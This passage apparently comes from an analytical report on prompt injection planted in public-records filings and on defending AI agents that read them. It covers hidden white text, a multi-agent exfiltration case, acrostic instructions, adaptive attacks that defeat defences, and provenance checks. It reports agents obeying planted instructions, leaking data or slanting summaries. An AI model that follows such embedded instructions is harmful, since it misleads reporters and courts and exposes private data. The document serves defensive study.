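CNJ distinguishes two risks. The first is that a tool might leak passwords, confidential data or its own instructions, which software can often recognise in an answer and block. The second is that a filing might change how the tool behaves, for example by making it favour one side. The resulting summary can look impartial and contain no forbidden words, so an output filter would not catch it. CNJ therefore wants protection to begin at ingestion, before the model reads anything.

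Under this plan, software would extract the text of Quillmere Paving's bid and record where each passage came from and how it looks, including its font size, colour, contrast with the background, position on the page, layer, opacity and any overlap with other objects. It would then separate the text a person would normally see from suspicious content, such as tiny letters, hidden layers, comments, unusual metadata and white text on a white background. Only the visible text would go into the model's main input, labelled as untrusted data.

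The system would quarantine Quillmere's white line, storing it with its page number and the reason for removing it so that a person could look at it later. Deleting the line would protect the model equally well but would destroy evidence. CNJ also wants courts to note the discovery in the case file, including what the system did with the text and which version of the model was running. It leaves any punishment to the judge. A newsroom also has reason to keep the line, because a contractor's attempt to manipulate an audit may be a story.

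The plan works only with original files, not with plain-text copies like those in Brazil's national repository of case data.

CNJ also recommends fixed output formats. A summary would have fields for the main facts, requests, legal arguments, relevant documents, disputed points and uncertainties, preferably with a page reference for each. This would make some attacks obvious. The hidden text in the Paraná petition was meant to replace any summary with a demand that the court grant the request, which would leave the fields unfilled. A fixed format would not reveal an attack that biased the choice of facts, because the fields would still be filled.

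An output filter could also stop a summarizing tool from issuing text that looks like a judgment. CNJ's examples of suspicious phrases include the Portuguese for "I convict". Filtering for such phrases would catch a crude attack, but it might also flag a legitimate summary that quotes an earlier ruling.

CNJ warns that human review can become a formality when courts handle many cases, unless reviewers have training, source references, logs and warnings about suspicious passages. A reviewer who sees only a fluent summary has little reason to check a passage deep in an appendix.

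Some courts have added defensive instructions, which need no new software. TJAC's *Nota Técnica 24/2026* (2026), from the state courts of Acre, adopts a set of 11 rules written at a federal appeals court. A judge or lawyer pastes them into a chatbot at the start of each session. Under these rules, the model should treat case documents as inert data and look for signs of planted instructions. If it finds a serious one, it should withhold its draft until the user confirms. It should also ask the user when a document seems to call for a different task.

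Anyone can use these rules immediately, but nothing forces the model to give them priority over the petition. Attackers have beaten similar methods. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore et al., 2026) describes an earlier study in which adaptive attacks broke most of twelve published defences more than 90% of the time. Marking untrusted text and repeating the user's request after it both failed more than 95% of the time. The Acre courts have also published their rules, so a litigant could test a hidden instruction against them before filing.

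### Comparing the page with the text layer

A screening tool doesn't need to know every way of hiding text. It can compare the words in the file with the words on the page, which is how *PhantomLint* works:

1. Take a block of text from the file and look for phrases that resemble instructions to an AI.
2. If there are any, find the smallest area of the page that the block occupies.
3. Turn that area into an image of what a person would see.
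4. Use OCR to read the image.
5. List the words that are in the file but not in the image. If they overlap with the suspicious phrases, report a hidden instruction.

The area has to be small because the same words might be visible elsewhere on the page and hide the mismatch. OCR can also read near-white letters that a person would miss, so the tool first blurs low-contrast areas.

The method found the hidden instructions in all 113 real documents that contained them. It raised three false alarms in 3,257 conference papers, or 0.092%. The perfect score is less impressive because many of the 113 documents were found by searching the web for stock phrases similar to those the method looks for. Its default list has ten English phrases, mostly about peer review and hiring. A court would need its own list, and even that would probably miss the hidden advocacy in Justice Zanin's case.

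Skipping the first step and comparing all the text would catch that passage, but it would take longer. PhantomLint needed an average of 68 seconds per paper on a laptop, even though it ran OCR only on suspicious areas. At that speed, a million filings would take one laptop about 790 days, or a hundred laptops about eight days.

The comparison would also need to work in both directions. PhantomLint looks for words that are in the file but missing from the page, so it would not report a page that shows Quillmere's name but has no text behind it. A search for the name would also miss that page. Reordered text could pass too, because every word is still there.

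### Innocent mismatches and visible instructions

Many mismatches have nothing to do with manipulation.

| Cause | What the comparison finds | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| Scanned page | An old OCR layer with misread words | Run OCR again and use the new text |
| Accessibility text | Image descriptions that most readers never see | Keep them, but label them as descriptions |
| Failed redaction | Readable text under a black bar | Quarantine it and decide separately whether anyone may use it |
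| Small print or unfamiliar letters | Genuine words that OCR could not read | Look at the page |

For searchable scans, comparing the text layer with the words visible on the page works better than rejecting all invisible text, since most of the words will match. But public records contain many poor scans, so the false-alarm rate will probably be higher than it was for neatly typeset conference papers. Two of PhantomLint's three false alarms came from foreign letters that OCR misread, and the third from text in a very small font.

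Accessibility text is harder to handle because it is useful but also an easy place to hide planted content. Failed redactions pose a different problem because the hidden text can be genuine, as it was under the black bars in the Epstein court filings. Deleting it could destroy evidence, but giving it to the model could put a victim's name in a report.

A filer might also exploit the quarantine. Suppose Quillmere has to disclose a lawsuit in its bid and prints the disclosure in tiny grey letters. The company has technically disclosed the lawsuit, but the screening software may keep it from the model. Nobody appears to have documented this trick, but the possibility is a good reason to tell the reporter whenever the software removes something.

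PhantomLint ignores visible instructions by design, because it would otherwise flag every article or court ruling that quotes one. A newsroom could add a detector that examines the wording, but such detectors can be weak. Thienpreecha and Subramanian gave a widely used detector, PromptGuard, only the extracted text of 973 PDFs with hidden instructions, and it caught 25%. Their own detector, which also used information about the structure of the PDF, missed only two. But when it had not been trained on instructions spelled out through an acrostic, it gave the altered file a higher score than its harmless counterpart only 42% of the time, which is worse than chance.

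Attackers can also easily change their wording. *AttriGuard* (2026) points out that an attacker can present a command as part of a routine procedure, and gives an example that contained no obvious command and passed a detector. Public records are full of routine procedures and instructions, so a detector strict enough to catch such text would probably flag many ordinary forms.

### Twenty planted filings in a million

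Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when planted content is rare. Suppose that 20 of a million filings contain planted instructions. A detector catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 0.5% of the clean filings. It will produce

20 × 0.95 = 19 true alerts

and

999,980 × 0.005 ≈ 5,000 false ones.

Only 19 of about 5,019 alerts, or 0.4%, are real. If a reporter spends two minutes on each, checking them all takes 167 hours, or about four working weeks, and one planted filing still gets through.

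The table keeps the detection rate at 95% and varies the false-alarm rate. The lowest rate is from PhantomLint, and the highest is from *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues, 2026). That paper's combination of filters wrongly flagged 4.8% of harmless samples, but reduced attack success from 71.4% to 11.3% on older models.

| False-alarm rate | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
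|---|---|---|---|
| 0.092% | 19 | 920 | 2% |
| 0.5% | 19 | 5,000 | 0.4% |
| 4.8% | 19 | 48,000 | 0.04% |

Neither test used public records, so the real numbers could be quite different. The share of alerts that are real also depends on how many filings are planted. If 2,000 of the million filings were planted instead of 20, the detector with a 0.5% false-alarm rate would catch 1,900 of them, and more than a quarter of its alerts would be real.

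A newsroom can reduce the work by screening only the filings its agent has read. If the agent opened 2,000 clean filings, the same detector would produce about ten false alerts, which a reporter could check in 20 minutes. Screening only the filings the agent cites would be even quicker but riskier, because an instruction to leave a company out may be in a filing the agent doesn't cite.

Quarantine also makes false alarms less disruptive. The software can set a suspicious passage aside without waiting for a person, and the agent can continue with the rest of the document. However, some innocent text will be missing from the analysis.

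### Designs that assume the model will obey

Several designs accept that a planted instruction will sometimes reach the model and work. They try to ensure that obeying it achieves little.

Suppose a reporter asks an agent to add up the county's payments to Quillmere and send the total to an editor. In a design called CaMeL, one model receives only this request and writes a short program to find the payment records, read the amount in each, add them up and send the result. A second model reads the records but cannot use any tools. Ordinary software runs the program and tracks which values came from the records. An instruction planted in a record to send the reporter's notes to Quillmere cannot add that step to the program, because the model that wrote the program never reads the records. The software can also apply rules before each action, such as allowing messages only to approved addresses.

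AgentSys restricts what can pass from a record to the main agent. Before reading a record, the main agent lists the fields it wants, such as a contract number, an amount and a date. A temporary agent reads the record and returns those fields, so the main agent never sees the full text. Wen, Xiao and colleagues (2026) found in *AGENTSYS* that this separation matters because an instruction stays in an ordinary agent's memory. In tasks with four tool calls, attacks on unprotected agents succeeded 61% of the time when the agent read the instruction after the first call and 15% when it read the instruction after the second.

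AgentSys checks that the answer is properly structured data, but a text field can still carry an instruction. For example, the field for a contractor's name could contain the name followed by a command. Fields limited to numbers, dates or choices from a fixed list are safer. *SoK* (2026) describes a related method in which the model extracts quotations from the documents and then writes its answer using only those quotations. This method is more flexible, but a quotation can also contain an instruction.

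The simplest restriction is to remove abilities that the agent doesn't need. An agent that answers questions about public records seldom has to send email, change files or make payments. It can use a read-only database account, and its answers can appear as plain text, which would have prevented the fake login page in vLex's assistant. Web access is harder to restrict. An agent that can visit any address could leak confidential information by including it in the address, and even an ordinary search reveals what the reporter is looking for.

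### Protection and lost usefulness

These designs prevent many unauthorised actions, but some also stop the agent from completing its task. In the table, usefulness is the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completes. Wen and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini, and Narisetty and colleagues tested a small Qwen model with Progent, which checks every tool call against a set of permissions. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, in systems where several agents work together.

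| Design | Model | Attack success, before and after | Usefulness, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | GPT-4o-mini | 30.7% to 0% | 63.5% to 30.0% |
| AgentSys | GPT-4o-mini | 30.7% to 0.8% | 63.5% to 64.4% |
| Progent | Qwen2.5-7B | 25.8% to 4.2% | 45.2% to 27.1%, under attack |
| CaMeL for each agent | Average of five models | 12.9% to 0.2% | 21.6 points lower, on a separate test |
| Multi-CaMeL | Average of five models | 12.9% to 0% | 24.8 points lower, on a separate test |

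AgentSys appears to perform best in this comparison, but its developers ran the comparison themselves and used a fairly weak model. CaMeL is more demanding because the model must write a working program before it sees any data. With a stronger model, CaMeL's developers reported a much smaller loss, from 84% of tasks completed without protection to 77% with CaMeL under attack. In tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, the loss from using CaMeL averaged 21.6 points across models and 13.4 points for the two strongest.

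CaMeL had very little to prevent with those two models, because without it the attacks succeeded 1.5% of the time against Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5. However, the attacks were well known, and new ones can be more effective. In *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), a recent model without a defence resisted every attack selected from an existing benchmark but failed against 17.5% of newly generated ones. CaMeL reduced that to 2.5%, but usefulness was only 27.5%. These three percentages are all multiples of 2.5, so the new set was probably small, perhaps 40 cases.

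Most of the tasks that CaMeL lost in the tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues failed because the plan was fixed before the agent had seen any data. This is a serious problem in investigations, where one document often leads to another. If Quillmere's bid names an unexpected subcontractor, an ordinary agent can look it up, but a fixed plan can do so only if it already includes that step. The design can also introduce mistakes. In some runs, one agent couldn't find data for the requested dates and returned data for nearby dates instead, and the plan continued unchanged. An audit could therefore report last year's payments as this year's.

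A fixed plan is probably worth its drawbacks for a routine audit, such as comparing each invoice with its contract. For an open-ended investigation, removing the agent's ability to send or change anything seems a better first step. This has almost no downside if the agent only has to answer questions.

### Results under adaptive attack

The few adaptive tests of these designs are encouraging. When Wen and colleagues targeted the fields that AgentSys passes to the main agent, the attack success rate rose from 0.8% to 1.4%. An automated attacker that revised its text after each failure reached 2.1% overall and 6.9% in banking tasks.

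Narisetty and colleagues attacked Progent by presenting the harmful action as a routine step that the user had already approved. The attack's success rate fell from 4.2% to 2.6%. The drop may partly reflect a weak attack, since the gentler wording probably also made the agent less likely to obey. The researchers note that nobody has put these designs through the kind of standard, independent adaptive testing that defeated many earlier defences. CaMeL's own developers have shown that it can leak information indirectly.

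Protection can also fail when agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system with one agent to search a database of job applicants, another to send messages and a third to coordinate them, all protected by CaMeL. The user asked it to send a summary to a colleague. An instruction planted in the database made the messaging agent also email the applicants' data to an outside address. The coordinator had included the summary in its request, and the messaging agent treated the entire request as coming from its user. Multi-CaMeL fixes this by sending instructions and data separately, and none of the tested attacks succeeded against it.

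### Why a slanted summary gets through

An agent that tells the reporter in its report that Quillmere's record is spotless is doing what it has permission to do. It has used no forbidden tool and sent nothing to a stranger. Narisetty and colleagues note that controls on actions do not prevent misleading summaries, and that CaMeL's developers explicitly excluded this problem from their goals.

The Qwen model never carried out a planted instruction in the office tasks, even without protection. In the case examined, the user had asked how many appointments there were on a certain day, and the agent ignored the planted instruction and answered the question. This suggests that agents may be safer when they only read and answer, as investigative agents often do. But the test counted only harmful actions, so it would have missed a slanted answer.

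Fixing the plan in advance doesn't solve the problem either. An audit program might stop if an invoice matches the contract and open the payment records if it doesn't. A planted instruction could make the reading model return the wrong amount, so that the invoice appears to match. The program would then stop without checking the payments, even though it had followed its plan correctly.

Restricting the fields the model can fill in helps only if they are the right ones. A yes-or-no field for "problems found" can't carry a hidden command, but Quillmere only needs the answer to be no. A safer design would have the model copy the invoice amount and the contract price, and have ordinary software calculate the difference. The software could also check that both figures appear on the visible page. Quillmere would then have to put a false figure in the record itself, which is a planted fact and leaves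 more evidence.

### Running the agent again without a document

One way to detect a slant is to remove a suspicious document, run the agent again and see whether the report changes. *CausalArmor* (2026) uses this idea to measure how much a passage influences an agent's behaviour. AttriGuard tests each action separately and, according to *AgentSentry* (2026), reruns the agent with a version of the outside text that is less able to steer it. CausalArmor and AttriGuard are mainly defences against unauthorised actions, but a newsroom could adapt their approach to test a report's findings.

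Suppose the agent reports an overpayment to Quillmere in 11 of 20 runs with the complete bid and in 19 of 20 runs without it. The white line may have caused the difference, but so may genuine information in the bid. Removing only the line would be a better test. If the agent then reports the overpayment in 19 of 20 runs, the line is the likely cause. One run of each version would prove little, because agents often give different answers to the same question. The logs that CNJ recommends would help someone repeat the analysis, since they record the versions of the model and its instructions.

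A planted fact needs a different interpretation. If a finding disappears when Quillmere's completion certificate is left out, the finding depends on Quillmere's own word. The certificate may still be true, but the reporter now knows to check it.

Removing one document at a time can fail when several contain the same text. If two bids carry the same instruction, the agent still reads it after either one is removed. Removing all of a filer's documents together avoids this and takes fewer runs. With ten runs per test, testing 200 documents separately takes 2,000 runs, but if they come from 15 filers, testing by filer takes 150. This method still misses text that Quillmere has planted through other companies.

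### Checking for omissions

To find a missing fact, software has to begin with the records and ask whether the report covers what matters in them.

In *COVERAGE-TRACE*, Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) test one source fact at a time to see whether a report reflects it. For an audit, their method might replace a $4 million overpayment with several other amounts while leaving the report unchanged. A language model then calculates how likely the report is given each version of the audit. Changing the amount should make a clear difference if the report mentions the overpayment, and little difference if it doesn't. They evaluated the method on 80 matched pairs of summaries. It is useful for checking a fact that the reporter already considers important, but somebody has to choose that fact first.

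Software can also learn what people usually consider important. In *OmitEHR*, Lin and Welch (2026) trained a system on clinicians' older medical summaries to predict which sentences from a patient's records a clinician would include. The system then looked for important sentences that an AI summary had left out. In a review of 25 hospital admissions, at least one of two doctors confirmed an average of 5.6 meaningful omissions per summary, compared with 3.3 for a method that used only language models.

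An audit office could try the same with its old reports, but a system trained on them might miss a new kind of fraud because earlier auditors never wrote about it. The medical results show that AI summaries leave out important facts even without an attack, so an omission is weak evidence of manipulation, though the reporter still needs the missing fact.

A simpler check is to require an entry for every contractor. If the county has 40, software can compare the agent's report with the official list and reject the report if any are missing. An agent that obeyed an instruction to leave Quillmere out would fail this check. The agent could still list Quillmere with "nothing found", so the reporter should open some of the files marked that way. If 30 contractors have that entry and the reporter picks ten at random, Quillmere has a one-in-three chance of being among them.

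## What provenance can prove about a record

A reporter can't tell from reading Quillmere Paving's bid whether Quillmere submitted it or whether someone changed it afterward. Answering those questions requires provenance, which is evidence of who created a record, when, and what has happened to it since. Good provenance makes a planted filing easier to trace and harder to alter. It doesn't prove that the filing is true, and a valid signature protects everything in the signed record, including any hidden instructions.

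### Five questions and five tools

A hash is a short fingerprint that software calculates from every byte of a file. SHA-256, a common method, produces a 256-bit hash for a file of any length, and changing a single comma in the file produces a completely different hash. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. A newsroom that hashed a filing in March can hash the county's copy in September and see whether the two are identical.

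The signer's software makes a digital signature by combining the file's hash with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the secret key was used to sign this exact file. A certificate links the key to a name, so the reader has to trust the certificate's issuer. To make a trusted timestamp, an outside service signs the file's hash together with the time. This proves that the file existed by then, though it could be years older.

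A custody log lists who received, copied or changed a record. To make old entries hard to rewrite, software can include the hash of the previous entry in each new one:

*h*ₙ = *H*(*h*ₙ₋₁ + entryₙ),

where *H* is the hash function and + joins the two pieces of data. If a clerk alters entry 12, its hash and all the later ones change, and they no longer match copies that outsiders hold. The clerk can still enter something false in the first place, or leave it out. Finally, an identity check compares a person with a document such as a passport.

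| Question | Hash | Signature | Trusted timestamp | Custody log | Identity check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who submitted it? | No | Shows whose key signed | No | Shows whom the custodian recorded | Yes, if it covers the person who files |
| Has it changed? | Yes, against a trusted earlier hash | Yes, since signing | Yes, since the timestamp | Only changes that someone recorded | No |
| When did it exist? | No | Only the time the signer gave | By the stated time | Recorded dates only | No |
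| Who has held it? | No | No | No | Yes, if the log is honest | No |
| Is it true? | No | No | No | No | No |

### Signed documents on GovInfo

The US Government Publishing Office (GPO) signs PDFs on GovInfo, its website for official federal publications. On a 2009 help page, GPO explained that it signs a document to give assurance that it "has not been altered since it was disseminated by GPO". The assurance doesn't cover anything that happened before publication. If someone changes the file, a red X appears next to GPO's seal. An unchanged copy stays valid when people save or email it.

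The signature is easy to lose. In 2020, GPO explained that it does not transfer when a user copies text out of the PDF. On the same page, GPO explained how to make a version that users could annotate by printing the file to a new PDF. The new file still displays the seal but has no signature. An agent that reads page images could see an official seal on a document that anyone might have edited, and an agent that reads extracted text would have no signature to check. Ordinary software should verify the original file before ingestion and pass the result to the agent separately.

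According to GPO's *Digital Content Solutions*, GPO also has an automated service that signs other agencies' PDFs and returns them with the agency's own seal. The signature shows that the file came through this service, but not that anyone reviewed the contents.

GovInfo mostly holds the government's own publications, such as laws, regulations and court opinions. Most records written by outsiders, where planted content is most likely, are held elsewhere.

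### EDGAR Next and the person behind a filing

EDGAR, the US database of securities filings, used to give each filer one set of access codes, which several people could share. Under new rules called EDGAR Next, each person who files needs the filer's authorisation and an individual login with multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. The SEC's *Keep Filing—Enroll in EDGAR Next Now* (2025) set a deadline of September 15, 2025, and nobody can now file without complying.

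The coverage is therefore complete, but it mostly benefits the SEC, which can identify the person who made each submission. Baker McKenzie's *The SEC adopts EDGAR Next* (2024) notes that this information is not public, so a newsroom's agent still sees only the filer's name.

A login is also limited proof of a filer's identity. Existing filers could enrol without notarised documents until December 19, 2025, and those who missed that deadline have to apply again with a notarised form, according to Dorsey & Whitney's *EDGAR Next*. Notarisation did not stop Robert Murray, who used a fake notary stamp on his application before the Fitbit hoax. The new system should make it harder to borrow or steal a real company's access, which is a different problem from inventing a company.

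### Identity checks at Companies House

Companies House, the UK registrar, once warned that it accepted information in good faith and that publication did not mean anyone had verified it, according to an old notice reproduced in the Law Society of Scotland's *Beware of Companies House disclaimers*. The registrar's legal objectives now include ensuring that the register is accurate and does not mislead the public. Since March 2024 it has had stronger powers to query what companies send, according to Companies House's *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act* (2024).

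Identity verification became compulsory on November 18, 2025, for new directors and people with significant control of a company, and existing ones had to comply over the next year. Companies House's *Identity verification is making the UK's company register more trustworthy* (2026) reports that about 90% of live companies have complied and that the checks led to more than 75,000 corrections of personal data. *Companies House starts targeted enforcement as identity checks reach 12 million appointments* (Salvador, 2026) gives a more exact figure of 88.1% for November 11, with another 11.4% on a route to compliance or enforcement. The registrar plans to mark the public register where people have missed the deadline. Until it does, an agent can't treat the absence of a warning as proof that a person's identity was verified.

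The checks cover the people who run and control a company, but not necessarily the person who files its documents. Checks on filers will begin no earlier than November 2027, a year later than planned, according to ICAEW's *Companies House* (2026). The software flaw let logged-in users file for other companies, so a company with fully verified directors could have had false accounts on its record that none of them had seen. In *WebFiling issue* (2026), Companies House has since confirmed a very small number of cases of unauthorised access or attempted changes, which it believes are linked.

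Companies House offers free email alerts for new filings on a chosen company. Directors can use them to catch filings they didn't make, and reporters can use them to save a copy of a document on the day it appears.

Companies House's *Why identity verification is good for business* (2025) describes the identity check as "designed solely to prove that people are who they say they are". A verified director can still sign false accounts, though investigators would then know whom to question.

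### Content credentials for photos

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose founders include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC, publishes a standard for attaching a signed history to a media file. A camera or editing program adds a manifest, which contains a hash of the content, a signature and statements about how the file was made. If someone later crops the picture in a compatible program, the program adds a second manifest that refers to the first.

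Some cameras, phones and image generators write these credentials, and the standard also covers PDFs, but no major public records system appears to require them. Many websites and programs remove the manifest, and a printout doesn't include it, although a watermark can sometimes help software find it again. Nearly all the photos already in public records lack credentials, so a missing credential is not evidence of forgery.

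C2PA is not designed to judge whether content is true. If Quillmere submits a signed photo of fresh asphalt, the credential may show which camera took the photo and that nobody has edited it, but the photo could be of another road. The manifest can also contain text that Quillmere wrote, so an agent should treat it as untrusted, like the rest of the file.

### Genuine filings with false contents

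In October 2026 the SEC sued two companies, alleging that they had used real filings to make a fraud look legitimate. *SEC alleges fake hedge fund forged seals to steal $130M* (Romero, 2026) describes the allegations, which no court has tested. DSJ Exchange filed a notice of a $100 million securities offering, and BG Wealth Sharing filed a form describing itself as an investment adviser exempt from full registration. The companies then allegedly made fake certificates with the SEC's seal and told investors to check the filings on the SEC's websites.

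A check for the filings would have found them, but it would have shown only that someone had submitted the forms. The Washington State Department of Financial Institutions warned that such filings do not mean the government has reviewed or approved a company. The scheme allegedly collected more than $130 million.

Checks outside the filings, however, found that BG Wealth's main office was a virtual mailbox, its US phone number was disconnected, and its supposed auditor appeared in no public registry of accounting firms. An investigative agent might have found the problem by comparing the filing with such registries, but would have missed it if it had only confirmed the filing's source.

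The case does not test EDGAR Next, because the Securities Commission of The Bahamas (2026) dates DSJ's notice to July 2025, two months before the general deadline, and BG Wealth's form went through a different system. Stronger logins could have helped identify who submitted the notice, but they would not have made its contents true.

### Quillmere's bid in a fully signed chain

Even if the county uses every tool in the table, Quillmere's bid still contains its line of white text, and the false completion certificate is still attached.

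1. A director proves their identity, logs in and signs the PDF. The signature covers the whole file, including the white text.
2. An outside service timestamps the hash.
3. The county records the delivery in its custody log, then signs and publishes the bid.
4. A newsroom downloads the bid and verifies both signatures, the timestamp and the log.
5. Software extracts the text and gives it to the agent.

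Every check passes, so the newsroom knows it has the exact file the director signed, including the false certificate and the instruction hidden in a white line. If an honest clerk had removed that line before publication, Quillmere's signature would no longer have matched. Screening software should therefore quarantine the line in a working copy and leave the signed original unchanged.

The agent or the reporter may also trust the bid more just because it is signed. A green tick next to the certificate could easily look like confirmation that the road was resurfaced. A clearer label would be "signed by Quillmere, unchanged since June 30".

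### What the signatures add

The signed chain makes it hard for Quillmere to blame the county. If the white line is in the file the director signed, the county did not add it later. Several of the Brazilian lawyers who faced fines said someone else had written the hidden text. A signature would not settle such a claim, because it shows whose key signed the file, not who typed each line. But it would narrow the search to people who could have changed the document before it was signed.

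Signatures also expose later edits. Suppose Quillmere replaces the certificate after a reporter starts asking questions. The new file has a different hash, and a good custody log shows both versions. An agent that kept the first hash can report the replacement, which may be more interesting than the certificate.

Provenance is perhaps most useful after a source turns out to be false. Suppose a newsroom's agent records the hash of every document it uses to support each claim. When an inspector finds that a road was never resurfaced, although a certificate says it was, the newsroom searches for the certificate's hash and finds six published claims that cite it. Four rest on the certificate alone, so editors withdraw them. The other two have separate support, and a reporter checks whether it is enough.

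A search for the hash would miss the county engineer's annual report, which is a different file but repeats the certificate's date. If the agent can establish that the report's date came from the certificate, it needs to record that too. Without that note, the false claim stays in circulation under the engineer's name.

### Labelling each claim in a report

The page references that Brazil's CNJ recommends take a reader to the right passage. A reader also needs to know whose word the passage is. An agent can mark each claim as self-reported (the filer's own statement), adjudicated (a finding by a court or similar body after a formal process) or independently measured (the result of an observation by someone with no stake in the answer). Part of a report on Quillmere might look like this:

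| Claim | Record | Kind of claim | Provenance check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quillmere states that it resurfaced the road in June | Completion certificate, page 2 | Self-reported | Signed by Quillmere; unchanged since June 30 |
| Quillmere overcharged on an earlier contract | Court judgment, page 11 | Adjudicated | Matches the court's copy; later appeals checked |
| The new asphalt is 3 cm thick instead of 5 cm | State laboratory's test report, page 4 | Independently measured | Signed by the laboratory; samples logged from road to laboratory |

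Each claim should have its own label, because one document can contain several kinds of claim. If a judgment repeats Quillmere's account of its costs before making a finding about them, that account is still self-reported. Even a finding can rest on little evidence. The court that penalised Nedko Nedev over the false bid for Avon entered a default judgment, which a court can give when a defendant doesn't respond, so a good label would include the word "default".

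Measurements have weaknesses too. If Quillmere chose where the laboratory drilled, the measured thickness is accurate for those spots but may not represent the whole road.

The agent should not take these labels from the documents, since Quillmere can write "independently verified" on its own certificate. Ordinary software can fill in the filer, the file's hash, the date of download and the result of the signature check. Deciding whether a sentence in a judgment is an allegation or a finding is harder and probably needs a model, so a reporter should check that label for any claim that matters.

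### What a second source is worth

Suppose one in twenty of the county's paving jobs was never done. Before reading anything about a particular job, a reporter should put the odds that it was never done at 1 to 19. Suppose also that a record alleging missing work is five times as likely to exist if the work is missing as if it was done. These illustrative figures show how much independence matters.

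With three independent records, the reporter multiplies the odds by five three times:

(1/19) × 5 × 5 × 5 = 125/19,

which is a probability of 125/144, or about 87%. But suppose a rival contractor sent the county an anonymous tip, an inspector copied it into a note, and an auditor copied the note into a memo. The three records then count as one:

(1/19) × 5 = 5/19,

which is a probability of 5/24, or about 21%.

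Often nobody knows whether the records are independent, and even a small suspicion of copying makes a large difference. Suppose a record alleging that the work is missing would exist 50% of the time if the work is missing and 10% of the time if it was done, which keeps the ratio at five. If the work was done, three independent records would all wrongly allege that it is missing 0.1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1), but three copies of one tip would do so 10% of the time, because only the tip has to be wrong.

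| Initial chance that all three records share one source | Probability that the work is missing |
|---|---|
| 0% | 87% |
| 1% | 77% |
| 10% | 44% |
| 50% | 25% |
| 100% | 21% |

Valid signatures don't help here. The inspector and the auditor can each sign their own document honestly, and the agent would see two trusted officials who agree. The agent has to look for signs of a common origin, such as shared wording or an unusual figure that appears in all three. A shared mistake is especially useful, because independent records of the same road should agree on its length but are unlikely to misspell its name in the same way.

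In August 2026, the SEC charged 38 supposed investment advisers with making false filings. According to the SEC's *False Forms ADV Filings* (2026), their ownership structures and figures were identical or nearly identical to those of many other supposed advisers, and they named one of two auditors, neither of which appeared in any public registry. An agent that read the filings one at a time could have counted 38 separate firms, but one that compared them would probably have noticed the repeated details.

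The most useful second source gets its information in a different way from the first. For example, if a tip leads a state laboratory to drill into a road, the laboratory's result still doesn't depend on what the tip said.

### What strict provenance would exclude

It makes more sense for a newsroom's agent to use an anonymous record to start an inquiry, but not to settle it, than to ignore every record without a verified author. Ignoring them all would remove many hoaxes but also some of the best evidence, such as an anonymous comment from a Quillmere employee. To corroborate that comment, the agent would need to look for something the employee couldn't have made up, like fuel receipts or photographs of the road.

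EDGAR's arrangement, in which the agency knows who filed but the public doesn't, is one compromise. A county employee with evidence against the county's own engineer would have good reason to avoid it, because it doesn't protect filers from the agency.

The same problem affects the rest of the chain when the custodian is under audit. The county runs the log, holds the signing key and decides which version to publish. If an official replaces an embarrassing inspection report and signs the new one, the signature is valid. A timestamp from an outside service would show that the new file existed by a certain date, but not that it replaced an earlier one.

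Old records, such as a paving contract typed in 1974, have no digital signature from when they were made. If the county signs a scan of the contract today, the signature can show that the scan hasn't changed since, but not whether the contract was altered in the previous fifty years. An agent that preferred signed records would tend to trust recent filings from well-equipped organisations over older filings or those from poorer organisations, which could bias an investigation even if nobody planted anything. "No signature available" is a more accurate label for the contract than "unverified", which sounds like a failed check.

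### Independent archives as a check on custodians

A reporter can compare an outside copy with the custodian's version. GPO's help pages from 2009 and 2020 survive in a web archive at the University of North Texas, so anyone can see what the office promised about its signatures at the time without relying on its current website.

Archives matter most when a custodian withdraws or replaces a record. The SEC removed the 38 advisers' filings from its website, which protects investors who might have believed them. But a reporter studying how the scheme worked, or an agent correcting an earlier report that cited one of the filings, may need the original. The Justice Department replaced thousands of badly redacted Epstein court filings with new versions, and an agent that has only the new versions can't tell what changed.

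A newsroom can check for changes without storing every file. A SHA-256 hash takes 32 bytes, so the hashes of a million filings fit into 32 megabytes. If the newsroom collects the hashes on the day of publication and has an outside service timestamp the list, the county can't later replace a filing without creating a mismatch. The hashes show that a file has changed but not how, so someone still has to keep copies of the important files.

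A mismatch between an archived copy and the current page is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove tampering. The county may have run OCR again or removed a victim's name. If it removed a name, an agent that quoted the archived copy could cause harm. Archives can also preserve a false filing without the correction that the custodian later published, so an agent should read the archived copy together with the current page.

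Copies in several archives are also less independent than they look. If two archives downloaded the inspection report after the county replaced it, their copies will match each other and the county's current version. The date of the earliest copy matters more than the number of copies. A report on an obscure county road may have no archived copy unless someone suspected a problem in time to save one.
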